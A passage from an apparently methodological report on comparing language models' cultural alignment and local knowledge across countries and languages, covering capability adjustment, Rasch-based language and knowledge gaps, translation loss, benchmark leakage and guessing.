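In words, the cultural alignment in measurement *i* is the sum of a baseline for model *j*, an effect of self-consistency, an effect of multilingual capability, and random error. Capability is the model's average score on three or four benchmarks in the language concerned. The slope β_fl can differ for each combination of model family *f* and language *l*, which gives eight slopes. This is called a mixed-effects model because it combines fixed slopes with baselines that vary randomly between models. Each model has its own baseline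 because repeated measurements of one model tend to be similar.

Among Gemma models, greater capability was associated with better alignment in all four languages. Among OpenAI models, the slope of alignment on capability was positive in English (.11, p = .04), uncertain in Portuguese (.089, p = .10), almost zero in Danish (.009, p = .89) and negative in Dutch (−.19, p = .004). Using the Gemma slope to adjust the OpenAI models' Dutch results would therefore shift them in the wrong direction.

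Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold: a model has to be good enough at a language to follow the instructions and know something about the country, but beyond that point other factors matter more. Their benchmark scores fit this idea. In Danish, Gemma's average rises from about 30% for the smallest model to 66% for the largest, while OpenAI's rises only from 67% to 74%, so the lowest-scoring OpenAI model roughly matches the highest-scoring Gemma model. But a real slope would also be hard to detect over such a narrow range, and three models per family are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

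Greater capability also did not reliably reduce the lean towards American values. In Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than they matched people in countries where Dutch is a native language. Three of the six did so in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. The larger Gemma models leaned less towards the United States in Dutch, but not in Portuguese or English.

### How less noise can look like better alignment

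Self-consistency was the strongest predictor of alignment in this study, with a coefficient of .62 (p far below .001). Coefficients depend on each predictor's units and spread, so this does not mean that consistency mattered nearly six times as much as OpenAI's English capability. Still, it was the clearest relationship in the data, and there is a simple statistical reason to expect it.

Random variation in a model's answers weakens their correlation with anything else. If the survey data contain no noise, then approximately

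observed alignment = underlying alignment × √self-consistency

Suppose that the underlying opinions of two models each correlate at .5 with those of Danes. The first model has a self-consistency of .36, so its observed alignment is .5 × .6 = .30. The second has a self-consistency of .64, so its observed alignment is .5 × .8 = .40. The second model scores higher only because it is more self-consistent, not because it understands Danes better.

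Noise was a serious problem. When Rystrøm and colleagues resampled the human survey responses, the resamples correlated with each other at between .66 and .84. The models' self-consistency was lower, especially outside English. The best alignment of any model was only about .4, while most pairs of countries in the survey data correlated at between .7 and .95.

Noise can therefore make one country's weaker models look less aligned with every population, as it may have done in the comparison by Haslett and colleagues. Controlling for consistency reduces this problem but may also remove part of the effect of capability, since more capable models are probably more consistent partly because they understand the questions better. The slopes above may therefore understate how much capability helps overall.

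### Larger models do not always do better

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested eight models' cultural knowledge in nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency. It found that instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow requests, did better than older ones, but here too larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

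For each domain, the researchers asked a model the same question about 170 countries and recorded the probability it gave to every possible answer. They then compared these probabilities to map which countries the model treats as similar. Unusually, the method ignores whether individual answers are correct. The map is summarised by how many distinct patterns it contains and how much the countries have in common. Currency should have many patterns and little overlap, since most countries have their own. Food should also have many patterns, but with a good deal of overlap, since neighbouring countries share ingredients and dishes.

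The human standard came from 80 people in 16 world regions, who ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to differ between countries. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that the eight-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than the 70-billion one. Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters scored about the same as each other. The researchers take this to mean that improvement levels off at around two billion parameters for instruction-tuned models. All eight models put food in the same category as currency, as if each country's cuisine were unique to it.

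This is decent evidence that size is a poor stand-in for this kind of cultural knowledge, as the success of the small GLM-4 in the study by Sukiennik and colleagues also suggested. It is weaker evidence for a plateau. The ranking covers only nine domains, so the order of two close models could be due to chance, and the study included no closed models and none above 70 billion parameters. Still, the score seems to capture something useful. In 1,200 simulated conversations about recipes, the Llama models, which had scored well, asked better questions and made more suitable suggestions than Gemma, which does well on older tests of facts.

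*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compared seven large models with three small ones and found that the large models generally showed stronger consensus in their answers about values in multicultural settings. Both studies draw on cultural consensus theory, an anthropological method that infers shared beliefs from patterns of agreement, but they measure different things. Consensus can rise simply because larger models' answers are less noisy. The two groups also differ in origin, since the Chinese Qwen family accounts for two of the three small models but only three of the seven large ones.

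Capability may help a great deal with recalling facts, a little with imitating survey answers and hardly at all with identifying which cuisines are related. A researcher therefore cannot use the slope between capability and scores on one cultural test to adjust scores on another.

### Scale and origin in moral dilemmas

In *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared how firmly Chinese and Western models keep to a moral choice when told it will have bad consequences. They note that the leading models from both groups rarely changed their choices, and suggest that "architectural scale rather than regional origin" determines this firmness.

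The figures behind this suggestion are reprinted from *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), an earlier study with a different purpose. The researchers gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as whether a woman should keep her brother's affair secret from his wife. After a model chose, they added bad consequences to its choice and good consequences to the alternative, and counted how often the model switched.

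GPT-4o switched in 5.6% of dilemmas. The Chinese Qwen2-72B and the American Llama-3-70B, which are close in size, both switched in 9–10%. The French Mistral-7B switched in 21.0% and Qwen2-7B in 31.9%. The similar rates for Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B support the suggestion by Liu and colleagues, as does the drop of about 22 percentage points from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2-72B.

The two small models have about the same number of parameters, yet their rates differ by almost 11 points, so size does not explain the gap. It could reflect country, company, training data or something else. Scale seems to matter more than origin for these models, but origin, or something that comes with it, might still matter among the weaker ones.

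It is also doubtful that the test measured firmness. Yuan and colleagues interpret a model keeping its answer as a sign of deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences. But they excluded Qwen2-7B from their analysis of value preferences because it too often gave different answers when they reworded the same dilemma. A model that changes its answer when the question is rephrased will also change it when someone adds two sentences about consequences. Some of the apparent effect of scale on moral outlook is therefore probably due to differences in comprehension.

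### Capability and political measures side by side

The US government's evaluations of Chinese models report capability and political behaviour together without adjusting either for the other. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. The same list of findings says that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

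A weaker model might repeat more false claims of every kind, so some of this gap could be due to capability. CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking is weak evidence that little of it is. On an expanded set of questions, both Kimi K2 Thinking and the older DeepSeek R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking was clearly stronger, solving 56.2% of the problems on a software engineering benchmark, compared with 44.6% for R1-0528. If greater capability made Chinese models less likely to repeat party narratives, Kimi K2 Thinking should have agreed with fewer talking points. In terms of the worked example, the slope seems to be close to zero, so the adjusted gap would be about the same as the raw gap.

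Two models are very few to estimate a slope from, and the only American model in that political comparison, GPT-5, was also among the most capable models in the evaluation. A better check would add American models as weak as DeepSeek and include false claims unrelated to China. If DeepSeek repeated those claims at the same rate as American models of similar strength, weakness would not explain its score on party narratives.

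CAISI has already used this kind of matching to compare the cost of using Chinese and American models. Because a price comparison can mislead if one model is much less capable, its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks. It also excluded those that cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. It scored 749 on CAISI's capability scale and DeepSeek scored 800, with margins of error of 46 and 28 points respectively. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

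This evaluation does not report a political comparison of the same pair, which would have been easy to interpret. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 two months later covers capability, security and safeguards, but does not measure party narratives either. The unadjusted 2025 figures are enough for a government office that only has to decide whether to use DeepSeek.

### Matching and the lack of overlap

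Matching has an advantage over regression because it does not require a slope. The researcher pairs each Chinese model with an American one of similar capability and averages the differences within pairs. In the invented example, only Chinese model 2 and American model 1 are similar enough to pair, so the estimate is the four-point difference between them.

But matching works only where the two countries' models overlap in capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated at the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 on the same scale. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives it more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. Neither American model had a Chinese counterpart in those data, so a matched study would have to leave them out. Its result would not apply to the strongest American models, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

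Regression can produce an estimate despite this problem, but only by extrapolating. In the invented example, the equation predicts that a Chinese model with a capability of 150 would score 76, four points above American model 2, although no such Chinese model exists. If the test contained some badly written questions that no model could answer as intended, scores might level off at 72 and the gap at the top would disappear, but the equation would still predict 76. A simple precaution is to plot capability for both groups before adjusting, and to report the adjusted gap only for the range in which both have models.

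Matching models on one characteristic can also create a mismatch on another. GPT-5.4 mini, the small version of an American model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, its developer's flagship, have similar capability scores. But the flagship is probably much larger and may have memorised more obscure facts, which alone could give it a higher score on a test of local customs. Ideally a researcher would match on size and compute as well. For example, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B have almost the same compute and capability in Epoch AI's data, although Qwen3-235B has about twice as many total parameters. Each further requirement leaves fewer pairs to compare.

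The figures needed to estimate training compute are also often missing. Ren and colleagues could estimate it for only 21 of their 26 chat models, usually by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Developers of closed models often keep both numbers secret, so an analysis that drops models with unknown compute would tend to lose the best American models and keep the best Chinese ones. A capability score avoids this problem because anyone with access to a model can test it.

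### When adjustment removes a real effect

Adjusting for capability can understate the effect of content rules when capability is a mediator, meaning that the rules act partly by changing it. More data would not solve this problem. Suppose that content rules lead a Chinese company to delete much of the modern history from its training text, and that its model then scores eight points lower on a test of political history. If three of those points come from a general loss of knowledge that also lowers the capability score, adjusting for capability would reduce the gap to five points, even though the rules caused all eight.

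Adjustment can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose an American and a Chinese company have equal budgets. The American company trains almost entirely on English text, and its model scores 150 on a capability index made up of English tests. The Chinese company spends a third of its budget on Chinese text, so its model scores 12 points higher than the American model on Chinese customs but only 145 on the index. With a slope of 1, the adjusted gap is 12 + 5 = 17 points. The extra 5 points are meant to correct for lower general capability, but the Chinese model may be weaker only in English, because its company spent part of the budget on Chinese text instead.

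Capability tests may also contain cultural material, so adjusting for their scores would hide part of the difference under study. Before adjusting, a researcher therefore needs to know how much of the score reflects reasoning, how much skill in the test's language, and how much familiarity with a particular place.

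## Separating language skill from local knowledge

A model can miss a question about Chinese customs because it does not know the custom or because it does not understand the question well. To tell these causes apart, a researcher can vary the language of the questions separately from the country they are about. Comparing the same model's scores across these conditions cancels out anything that helps it equally in all of them, so the researcher does not need a capability score from other tests.

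### Four combinations of language and culture

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, built such a test from BLEnD, an existing set of questions about everyday life. One question asks at what age children start preschool. The researchers asked it about the United States and about China, in English and in Chinese, which gives four combinations. They did the same for Spain, Indonesia, South Korea, Iran and West Java, with 500 questions per combination, and tested eight models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got these scores:

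| Language of the question | About the United States | About China |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 70 |
| Chinese | 82 | 76 |

Switching the test from English to Chinese raised Claude's score on Chinese life by six points and lowered its score on American life by one. The gap between the two scores, in America's favour, would have been 13 points in an English-only test and six in a Chinese-only test.

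The other models also tended to do better when the language matched the culture. On average, the eight models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia in Indonesian. They scored about one point lower on questions about Iran in Persian, which Ying and colleagues attribute to models such as Bloomz-7B that were trained on little or no Persian.

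These gains are surprising because the same models usually do better in English. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3% in English and 60.8% in a Chinese translation, and Llama-3-8B scored 64.4% and 54.5%. Using Chinese therefore seems to make questions harder for the models to understand but facts about China easier to recall.

The four scores are not enough to measure both effects. Suppose that asking in Chinese costs a model *p* points on any question because its Chinese is weaker. Suppose also that Chinese gives it *c* extra points on Chinese life, and that English gives it *a* extra points on American life. Claude's scores then imply

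- questions about China: c − p = 6
- questions about the United States: −a − p = −1

There are three unknowns and only two equations, but if none of the unknowns can be negative, *p* is between 0 and 1 and *c* is between 6 and 7. These ranges are narrow because Claude loses so little in Chinese. For a model that scored 70 on Chinese life in both languages but fell from 80 to 65 on American life, *p* and *c* could both be anything from 0 to 15. Language may make no difference to its scores on Chinese life, or a large benefit and a large cost may cancel out.

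Comparing scores between the two countries is also risky. The questions about China are the same in both languages, but the American versions have their own answer key and may be easier.

Ying and colleagues also examined three small models for signs of language-specific knowledge. For each question, they recorded the most active neurons in every layer and calculated the share that were active when they asked in the local language but not in English. Across six languages, the share was 66% for the Chinese Qwen2.5-7B and 57% for the American Llama-3-8B, but 67% for Llama-3-8B's multilingual successor, Llama-3.1-8B. Better language coverage within one American model family was therefore enough to close the gap, so the gap is weak evidence that country of origin matters.

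### Ability and difficulty on one scale

To measure the language penalty directly, a test also needs questions that require no local knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) added such questions and tested 79 models in 13 languages, including French, Chinese, Nepali and Telugu.

The culture-agnostic questions, 2,058 per language, came from Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU in which people have marked the questions that need no cultural knowledge. The culture-specific questions came from regional exams and similar local sources, with about 1,000 each for Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Korean, but only 139 for French, 75 for Polish and 73 for Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4 translated these culture-specific questions into English. Native speakers then removed poor translations and questions that did not depend on local culture.

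Percentages are hard to compare between an easy test and a hard one, so subtracting the percentage lost on general questions from the percentage lost or gained on cultural ones can mislead. The same small loss of skill can lower a model's score by many points on a test where it was getting half the answers right, but barely change its score on a test where it was getting nearly everything right.

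Zhang and colleagues therefore used the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, and predicts the probability of a correct answer from the difference between them:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. That chance rises to 73% if its ability is one logit higher and to 88% if it is two logits higher. Each extra logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

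Fitting the model means adjusting all the abilities and difficulties until the predicted probabilities match the actual right and wrong answers as closely as possible. Zhang and colleagues gave each language model a separate ability for each combination of question type and language. They assumed that a question is equally difficult in both languages, so any difference in the results counts as a difference in ability.

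They then defined three gaps for each model and language:

- GlobalGap = ability on culture-agnostic questions in the local language − ability on the same questions in English
- LocalGap = ability on culture-specific questions in the local language − ability on the same questions in English
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures language proficiency. LocalGap mixes proficiency with access to local knowledge, and KnowledgeGap, which is LocalGap minus GlobalGap, is supposed to isolate the knowledge. If a model is 0.5 logits worse in Chinese on general questions and 0.2 logits better on cultural ones, its KnowledgeGap is 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7.

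An example with no knowledge advantage shows why the logit scale matters. Suppose a model gets 95% of the general questions and 50% of the cultural questions right in English, and its ability is one logit lower in the local language on every question. Its scores in the local language fall to about 87% and 27%. Subtracting percentages would wrongly suggest that the local language puts the model at a 15- or 16-point disadvantage on cultural knowledge. In logits both losses are 1, so the KnowledgeGap is correctly zero.

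The Rasch model can't show whether the cultural questions are harder than the general ones, because the two sets share no questions and each AI model has a separate ability on each set. If every cultural question were a logit harder and every cultural ability a logit higher, the predictions would be the same. This doesn't affect the gaps, because the extra logit cancels in a comparison between the two languages.

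The subtraction requires a logit to represent the same amount of skill in both sets. The Rasch model assumes that all questions separate strong from weak models equally sharply. Suppose that weak Chinese lowers a model's estimated ability by one logit on technical exam questions but only 0.6 on questions about festivals, because the festival questions use simpler words. The KnowledgeGap would be 0.4 even if the model recalled facts about festivals equally well in both languages.

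### English usually wins on skill, the local language on knowledge

GlobalGap averaged −0.79 and was never positive in the main results, so every model did better on general questions in English. A gap of this size would reduce a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 70% to about 51%. The gap was smaller in French (−0.37) and Chinese (−0.44).

LocalGap was mixed. It averaged +0.48 in Chinese and +0.42 in French, but it was close to zero or negative in most other languages. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues grouped the languages by how much digital text and other data exist for them:

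| Resource level | Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

Averaged over the 13 languages, LocalGap is about −0.04 and KnowledgeGap about 0.75. According to the decomposition, the choice between English and the local language matters a great deal, but the knowledge advantage and the language penalty almost cancel. A researcher who looked only at answers to cultural questions would therefore have concluded that the choice makes little difference.

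This pattern appears in models from every region, including American ones, so the KnowledgeGap seems to mostly reflect how language models store facts. A positive value is not by itself evidence of a cultural difference between developers.

The 98% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every model answered the same questions in each language. A flaw in the Nepali questions, for example, could raise the KnowledgeGap for all models at once.

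The KnowledgeGap is highest for Telugu and Nepali, which is a little suspicious. Models have probably seen the least local text in these languages, so we might expect only a small advantage in recalling local facts. These languages also have by far the largest proficiency penalty, and anything that exaggerates that penalty also increases the KnowledgeGap. However, these are only two languages, and the correlation between resource level and KnowledgeGap across all 13 languages is weak (−0.30).

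General capability still affects the gaps. LocalGap tended to grow with model size in the four model families that Zhang and colleagues examined, steeply for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 but hardly at all for Qwen 3. KnowledgeGap also tended to grow with size, but less regularly, and in Qwen 3.5 it peaked at around nine billion parameters. The four closed American models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest language penalties and in most cases answered cultural questions better in the local language.

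Crossing language with question type removes any part of capability that raises all four abilities equally. It doesn't remove the part that changes the gaps between them, so researchers who compare countries on these gaps still need models of similar size or strength.

### How much of the home advantage is knowledge

Zhang and colleagues compared each region's models with all the other models on that region's language. On Chinese cultural questions, the Chinese models had an average LocalGap of 1.07, compared with 0.28 for the others, a home advantage of 0.79 logits. The Chinese models' KnowledgeGap was 1.44, compared with 0.74 for the others, a difference of 0.70.

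LocalGap is the sum of KnowledgeGap and GlobalGap, so the remaining 0.09 must come from the Chinese models' smaller proficiency penalty in Chinese. The same subtraction works for the other regions:

| Models and language | Models from the region | Home advantage in LocalGap | Knowledge part | Proficiency part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models on Chinese | 6 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| UAE models on Arabic | 2 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
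| French models on French | 3 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| European models on French, Polish, Dutch and Greek | 2 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.19 |

Local knowledge accounts for almost nine-tenths of the Chinese models' advantage. That part is enough to double the odds of a correct answer, for instance by raising a model's chance from 50% to 67%. Working in Chinese hurt the Chinese models' performance only slightly less than the other models', probably because most large models have now been trained on a lot of Chinese text.

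Proficiency matters more for Arabic, where it accounts for about a third of the advantage. The UAE models had a GlobalGap of −0.43 in Arabic, compared with −0.77 for other models. The European models' small advantage comes entirely from proficiency. Both models belong to EuroLLM, a project that trains models on many European languages. This training might improve their skill in each language without adding much knowledge of any one country.

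These groups are small samples of each region's models. Both UAE models are versions of Jais 2, and all three French models come from Mistral AI. Zhang and colleagues list 27 versions of Chinese-built multilingual models, but this comparison includes only six, probably because the main results use a selection meant to cover different families, regions and sizes.

The French figure is especially uncertain because it depends on only 139 cultural questions. Chance could easily shift a single model's LocalGap by around a quarter of a logit, which is close to the whole French advantage, and averaging three models only partly reduces this error. The Chinese result is better supported because it comes from twice as many models and 1,000 questions.

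A more basic problem with calling this a knowledge advantage is that LocalGap compares a model with itself in English, so it doesn't measure how much the model knows about China. Suppose an American model has an ability of 1.5 on Chinese culture when asked in Chinese and 1.2 when asked in English, while a Chinese model has 1.5 and 0.4. They do equally well in Chinese, but the American model's LocalGap is 0.3 and the Chinese model's is 1.1, only because the Chinese model does worse on Chinese culture in English.

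The 0.70 logits could therefore mean that Chinese models know more about China or that their knowledge of China depends more on the Chinese language, and the home-advantage figures can't show which.

The fitted abilities could help, however. A researcher could subtract each model's ability on general questions in Chinese from its ability on cultural questions in Chinese, then compare the results for Chinese and American models. This would adjust for both general capability and skill in Chinese, and would use the cultural questions only in their original wording. It would also assume that one extra logit of general ability in Chinese comes with one extra logit of cultural ability. The same kind of assumption about slopes causes trouble when researchers adjust for capability scores.

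### Translation in opposite directions

The direction of translation may inflate the KnowledgeGap. The culture-agnostic questions began in English, so the local-language version is a translation. The culture-specific questions began in the local language, so the English version is a translation. If translated questions are harder to answer, both sets of questions make the local language look better for cultural knowledge than it is:

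- GlobalGap = −language penalty − loss from translating general questions
- LocalGap = −language penalty + knowledge advantage + loss from translating cultural questions
- KnowledgeGap = knowledge advantage + both translation losses

If each loss were 0.2 logits, an observed KnowledgeGap of 0.75 would correspond to a real advantage of only 0.35. This follows from the design, and Zhang and colleagues do not estimate the losses. The loss on cultural questions should be limited, because native speakers checked the translations and the researchers kept only those that preserved the meaning. They did not similarly check the general questions, which come from Global-MMLU. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) lists Global-MMLU among benchmarks whose translation methods have limitations.

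Other studies suggest that translation losses can be large. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied machine translations of five English benchmarks, including MMLU. In one French question, "wrong" in the moral sense was translated as "faux", which means factually false. Translation errors were associated with accuracy about 6–8 percentage points lower, even after controlling for whether a model could answer the English original.

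Human translators also make mistakes. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a mathematics problem in which every second glass costs less. In the human translation into German, each additional glass costs less, which changes the answer.

The choice of translator can affect scores even when the questions stay the same. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They scored 91.2% in English, 87.1% on translations by a language model and 81.2% on translations by people. In logits, the loss relative to English is roughly 0.43 with the machine translations and 0.88 with the human ones. The difference between these losses is more than half the size of the average GlobalGap that Zhang and colleagues found. This is probably because language models translate closely and produce text that is easy for other models to process,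 so a low score on a human translation does not necessarily mean that the translation is bad.

Translation loss is also hard to distinguish from a real knowledge advantage. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of practical tasks set in particular cultures, accuracy was 36.4% with English translations, about eight points lower than with the original wording. The researchers suggest that translation may lose some cultural nuance. But the models might also have recalled the facts less easily in English, which is the effect KnowledgeGap is meant to measure. For example, a model that learned about a Chinese festival in Chinese may recall less about it when given the festival's English name, even if the translation is accurate.

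Translation is less likely to distort the comparison between countries than the average KnowledgeGap. If translation lowers the scores of Chinese and other models by the same number of logits, the losses cancel when one group's KnowledgeGap is subtracted from the other's, and the 0.70 difference is unaffected. Thellmann and colleagues offer some support for equal losses, since removing the estimated effect of translation errors mostly changed the models' scores and not their ranking. But rankings can stay the same when losses differ. A model that leads another by 15 points stays ahead even if it loses five more points than the other to bad translations.

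The losses could differ by country. A model with excellent English may work out what a clumsy English translation of a Chinese question means, while a Chinese model with weaker English may not. That would exaggerate the Chinese models' home advantage. But a Chinese model may recognise the Chinese phrase behind a literal translation, which would make the advantage look smaller. Zhang and colleagues' assumption that questions are equally difficult in both languages is also doubtful, because *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) found that translated questions only partly keep their order of difficulty.

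One way to measure the losses would be to add general questions originally written in the local language, such as chemistry questions from Chinese exams, and translate them into English. Suppose GlobalGap were −0.8 on chemistry questions originally written in English and −0.4 on equivalent ones originally written in Chinese. If the translation loss is the same in both directions, it is 0.2 and the language penalty is 0.6.

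### Leaked questions and guessing

If a model has seen the test questions during training, its memory of them will raise its ability estimate in the Rasch model, even if it is no more capable. The Chinese cultural questions come from CMMLU, a public set of exam questions, and the English translations are new. A model that had memorised CMMLU would therefore do better in Chinese than in English, which would look like an advantage in local knowledge.

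Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, tested 35 open models for leaks of CMMLU, MMLU and two other exam sets. They put each question's four answer options in all 24 possible orders and calculated the probability each model gave each version. A model that has never seen a question should not strongly favour the published order, so a leak is likely if that order is the most probable. Alibaba's Qwen family showed the most leakage. This matters for the home-advantage result because most of the Chinese models that Zhang and colleagues list are Qwen models, though the versions they list are mostly newer than those Ni and colleagues tested.

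Leaks affect models from other countries too. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) found signs of leaks in almost all of the seven popular models it tested, on almost all of the seven benchmarks. Leaks of the English MMLU would also increase the KnowledgeGap, because they inflate a model's score on general questions in English. These effects cancel out in the home advantage if all models have memorised similar amounts, so only extra memorisation by the Chinese models would distort it.

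That extra amount would have to be large to explain the whole result. Suppose a Chinese model would get 70% of the cultural questions right in Chinese without any leaks. A gain of 0.70 logits would raise its score to about 82%. If it always answers memorised questions correctly, it would need to have memorised around 40% of the test, beyond whatever the other models had memorised. A smaller leak could still account for part of the advantage. The best check would be to test the models on questions written after their training.

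Weak models cause a different problem because they can get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. Zhang and colleagues kept only models that scored above 35% on every set of questions. This removes models that were only guessing, but guessing can still distort the results for the rest because the Rasch model has no term for it.

Suppose again that a model has no knowledge advantage and loses one logit in the local language on both kinds of question. It knows 80% of the general answers in English and 60% in the local language, and 30% of the cultural answers in English and 14% in the local language. After guessing the rest, it scores 85% and 70% on the general questions, and about 48% and 35% on the cultural ones. Guesses make up a larger share of the cultural scores, so they hide more of the cultural loss. The general loss appears as 0.90 logits and the cultural loss as 0.51, so the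 model shows a false KnowledgeGap of about 0.39 and would just pass the filter.

Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the closed American models also had positive KnowledgeGaps in nearly every language and presumably guessed little. But it could explain much of the result for small models in languages such as Nepali.

The filter may also remove models that matter for comparing countries. If it applies to all 13 languages, it would remove a model that is excellent in Chinese and English but poor in Telugu, even though that model might have one of the largest home advantages.

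### Knowing a norm and applying it

Even after accounting for language, a model may answer a cultural question wrongly because it fails to apply customs it has learned, not because it lacks the knowledge. *CultureForest* (2026) tries to separate these two causes using 5,378 scenarios from 53 countries and regions. Each scenario depends on three cultural norms. In one, a young man in Kabul greets his female cousin at a family party, and the relevant norms are about using the right hand, touching people of the opposite sex and winking.

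The test has three versions. In the easy version, a model picks the one appropriate behaviour out of four. In the medium version, it judges the four behaviours one at a time and has to get all of them right. In the hard version, it describes what the person should do, and a small trained model marks the answer against the norms on a scale from −100 to 100. Some of the results were:

| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (−100 to 100) |
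|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 50.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 94.8 | 51.4 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0 | 25.0 | 50.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 80.4 | 0.5 | 28.0 |

The scoring rule exaggerates the drop from the easy scores to the medium ones, because a model must judge all four behaviours correctly to get a medium question right. A model that judged each behaviour correctly 84% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only about half the time. Phi-3.5-mini did much worse than random guessing, which would score about 6%. It probably gave the same verdict on nearly every behaviour, which is a different problem from not knowing the customs.

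These results could easily mislead someone comparing countries. The easy and medium versions use the same scenarios and norms, but DeepSeek-V3 scores slightly above GPT-5.2 on the easy version and 28 points below it on the medium one. Missing cultural knowledge is therefore probably not the main reason for DeepSeek-V3's low score on the medium version. Qwen3.5-Plus, which is also Chinese, does about as well as the American models on both versions.

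The researchers tested knowledge separately by asking each model whether a norm was true and whether its opposite was true. They counted a model as knowing the norm only if it got both right. Models had higher medium accuracy on scenarios where they knew at least two of the three norms than on the rest. But GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy of the leading models while knowing the smallest share of the norms, so knowledge alone doesn't determine the score.

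Knowing the norms barely helped the smallest Qwen3.5 models (0.8 and two billion parameters) with the scenarios, but it clearly helped models with four billion parameters or more. The researchers conclude that the ability to reason with cultural knowledge emerges with scale. Guessing could also explain part of this pattern. A model that answered at random would pass the check on a norm a quarter of the time and would appear to know at least two of the three norms in about 16% of scenarios. If much of the small models' apparent knowledge is luck, it would not help them with the scenarios.

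The researchers also put the three relevant norms in the prompt, so that every model had the same information. All the models improved. The leading models gained by similar amounts, and their ranking stayed broadly the same. The researchers take this as evidence that failing to use knowledge is now a bigger obstacle than lacking it.

Reasoning may not fully explain the errors that remain. Extended reasoning before answering did not reliably help, and it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's medium score from 52.8% to 49.3%. Supplying the norms fills gaps in knowledge, but it also identifies which three of a country's many customs the test is about. This could help even a model that already knew all three, so the improvement probably overstates how much knowledge was missing.

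The same method could help compare models from different countries. If a Chinese model leads an American one on Chinese scenarios and the lead disappears when both have the norms in the prompt, the lead probably came from knowing the norms or which ones apply. If the lead remains, it more likely comes from differences in reasoning or in how the models judge borderline behaviour.

*CultureForest* does not report such a comparison, but it finds that the leading models rank the countries in a similar order. On the hard version, the correlations between their rankings are about .72 to .98. These correlations do not rule out a home advantage, because a correlation over 53 countries and regions is not sensitive to any one of them. If two models agreed on the order of all the others, but one put China first and the other put it last, their rankings would still correlate at .89.

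## Whether a test measures the same thing in every language

Comparing a model's answers in two languages is valid only if the questions are equivalent in both. Zhang and colleagues assumed that each question is equally difficult in English and in the local language. Psychologists faced this problem decades ago, when they gave the same test to people in several countries and had to decide whether a gap in scores came from the people or from the test.

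### Three kinds of bias in tests of people

*Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment*, an overview by van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), begins with a geography test that asks for the capital of Poland. Pupils in central Europe are more likely to know the answer than pupils in Australia. This difference is fair if the tester wants to measure knowledge of that fact, but it distorts a score meant to represent knowledge of geography in general. Bias is therefore a property of a particular comparison, so the same test can be biased between Germans and Japanese people but not between Germans and Danes.

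Construct bias occurs when the thing being measured is not the same in each group. For example, being a good son or daughter includes more obligations in China than in most Western countries, such as supporting elderly parents financially, so a Western questionnaire would miss part of what Chinese people mean by it.

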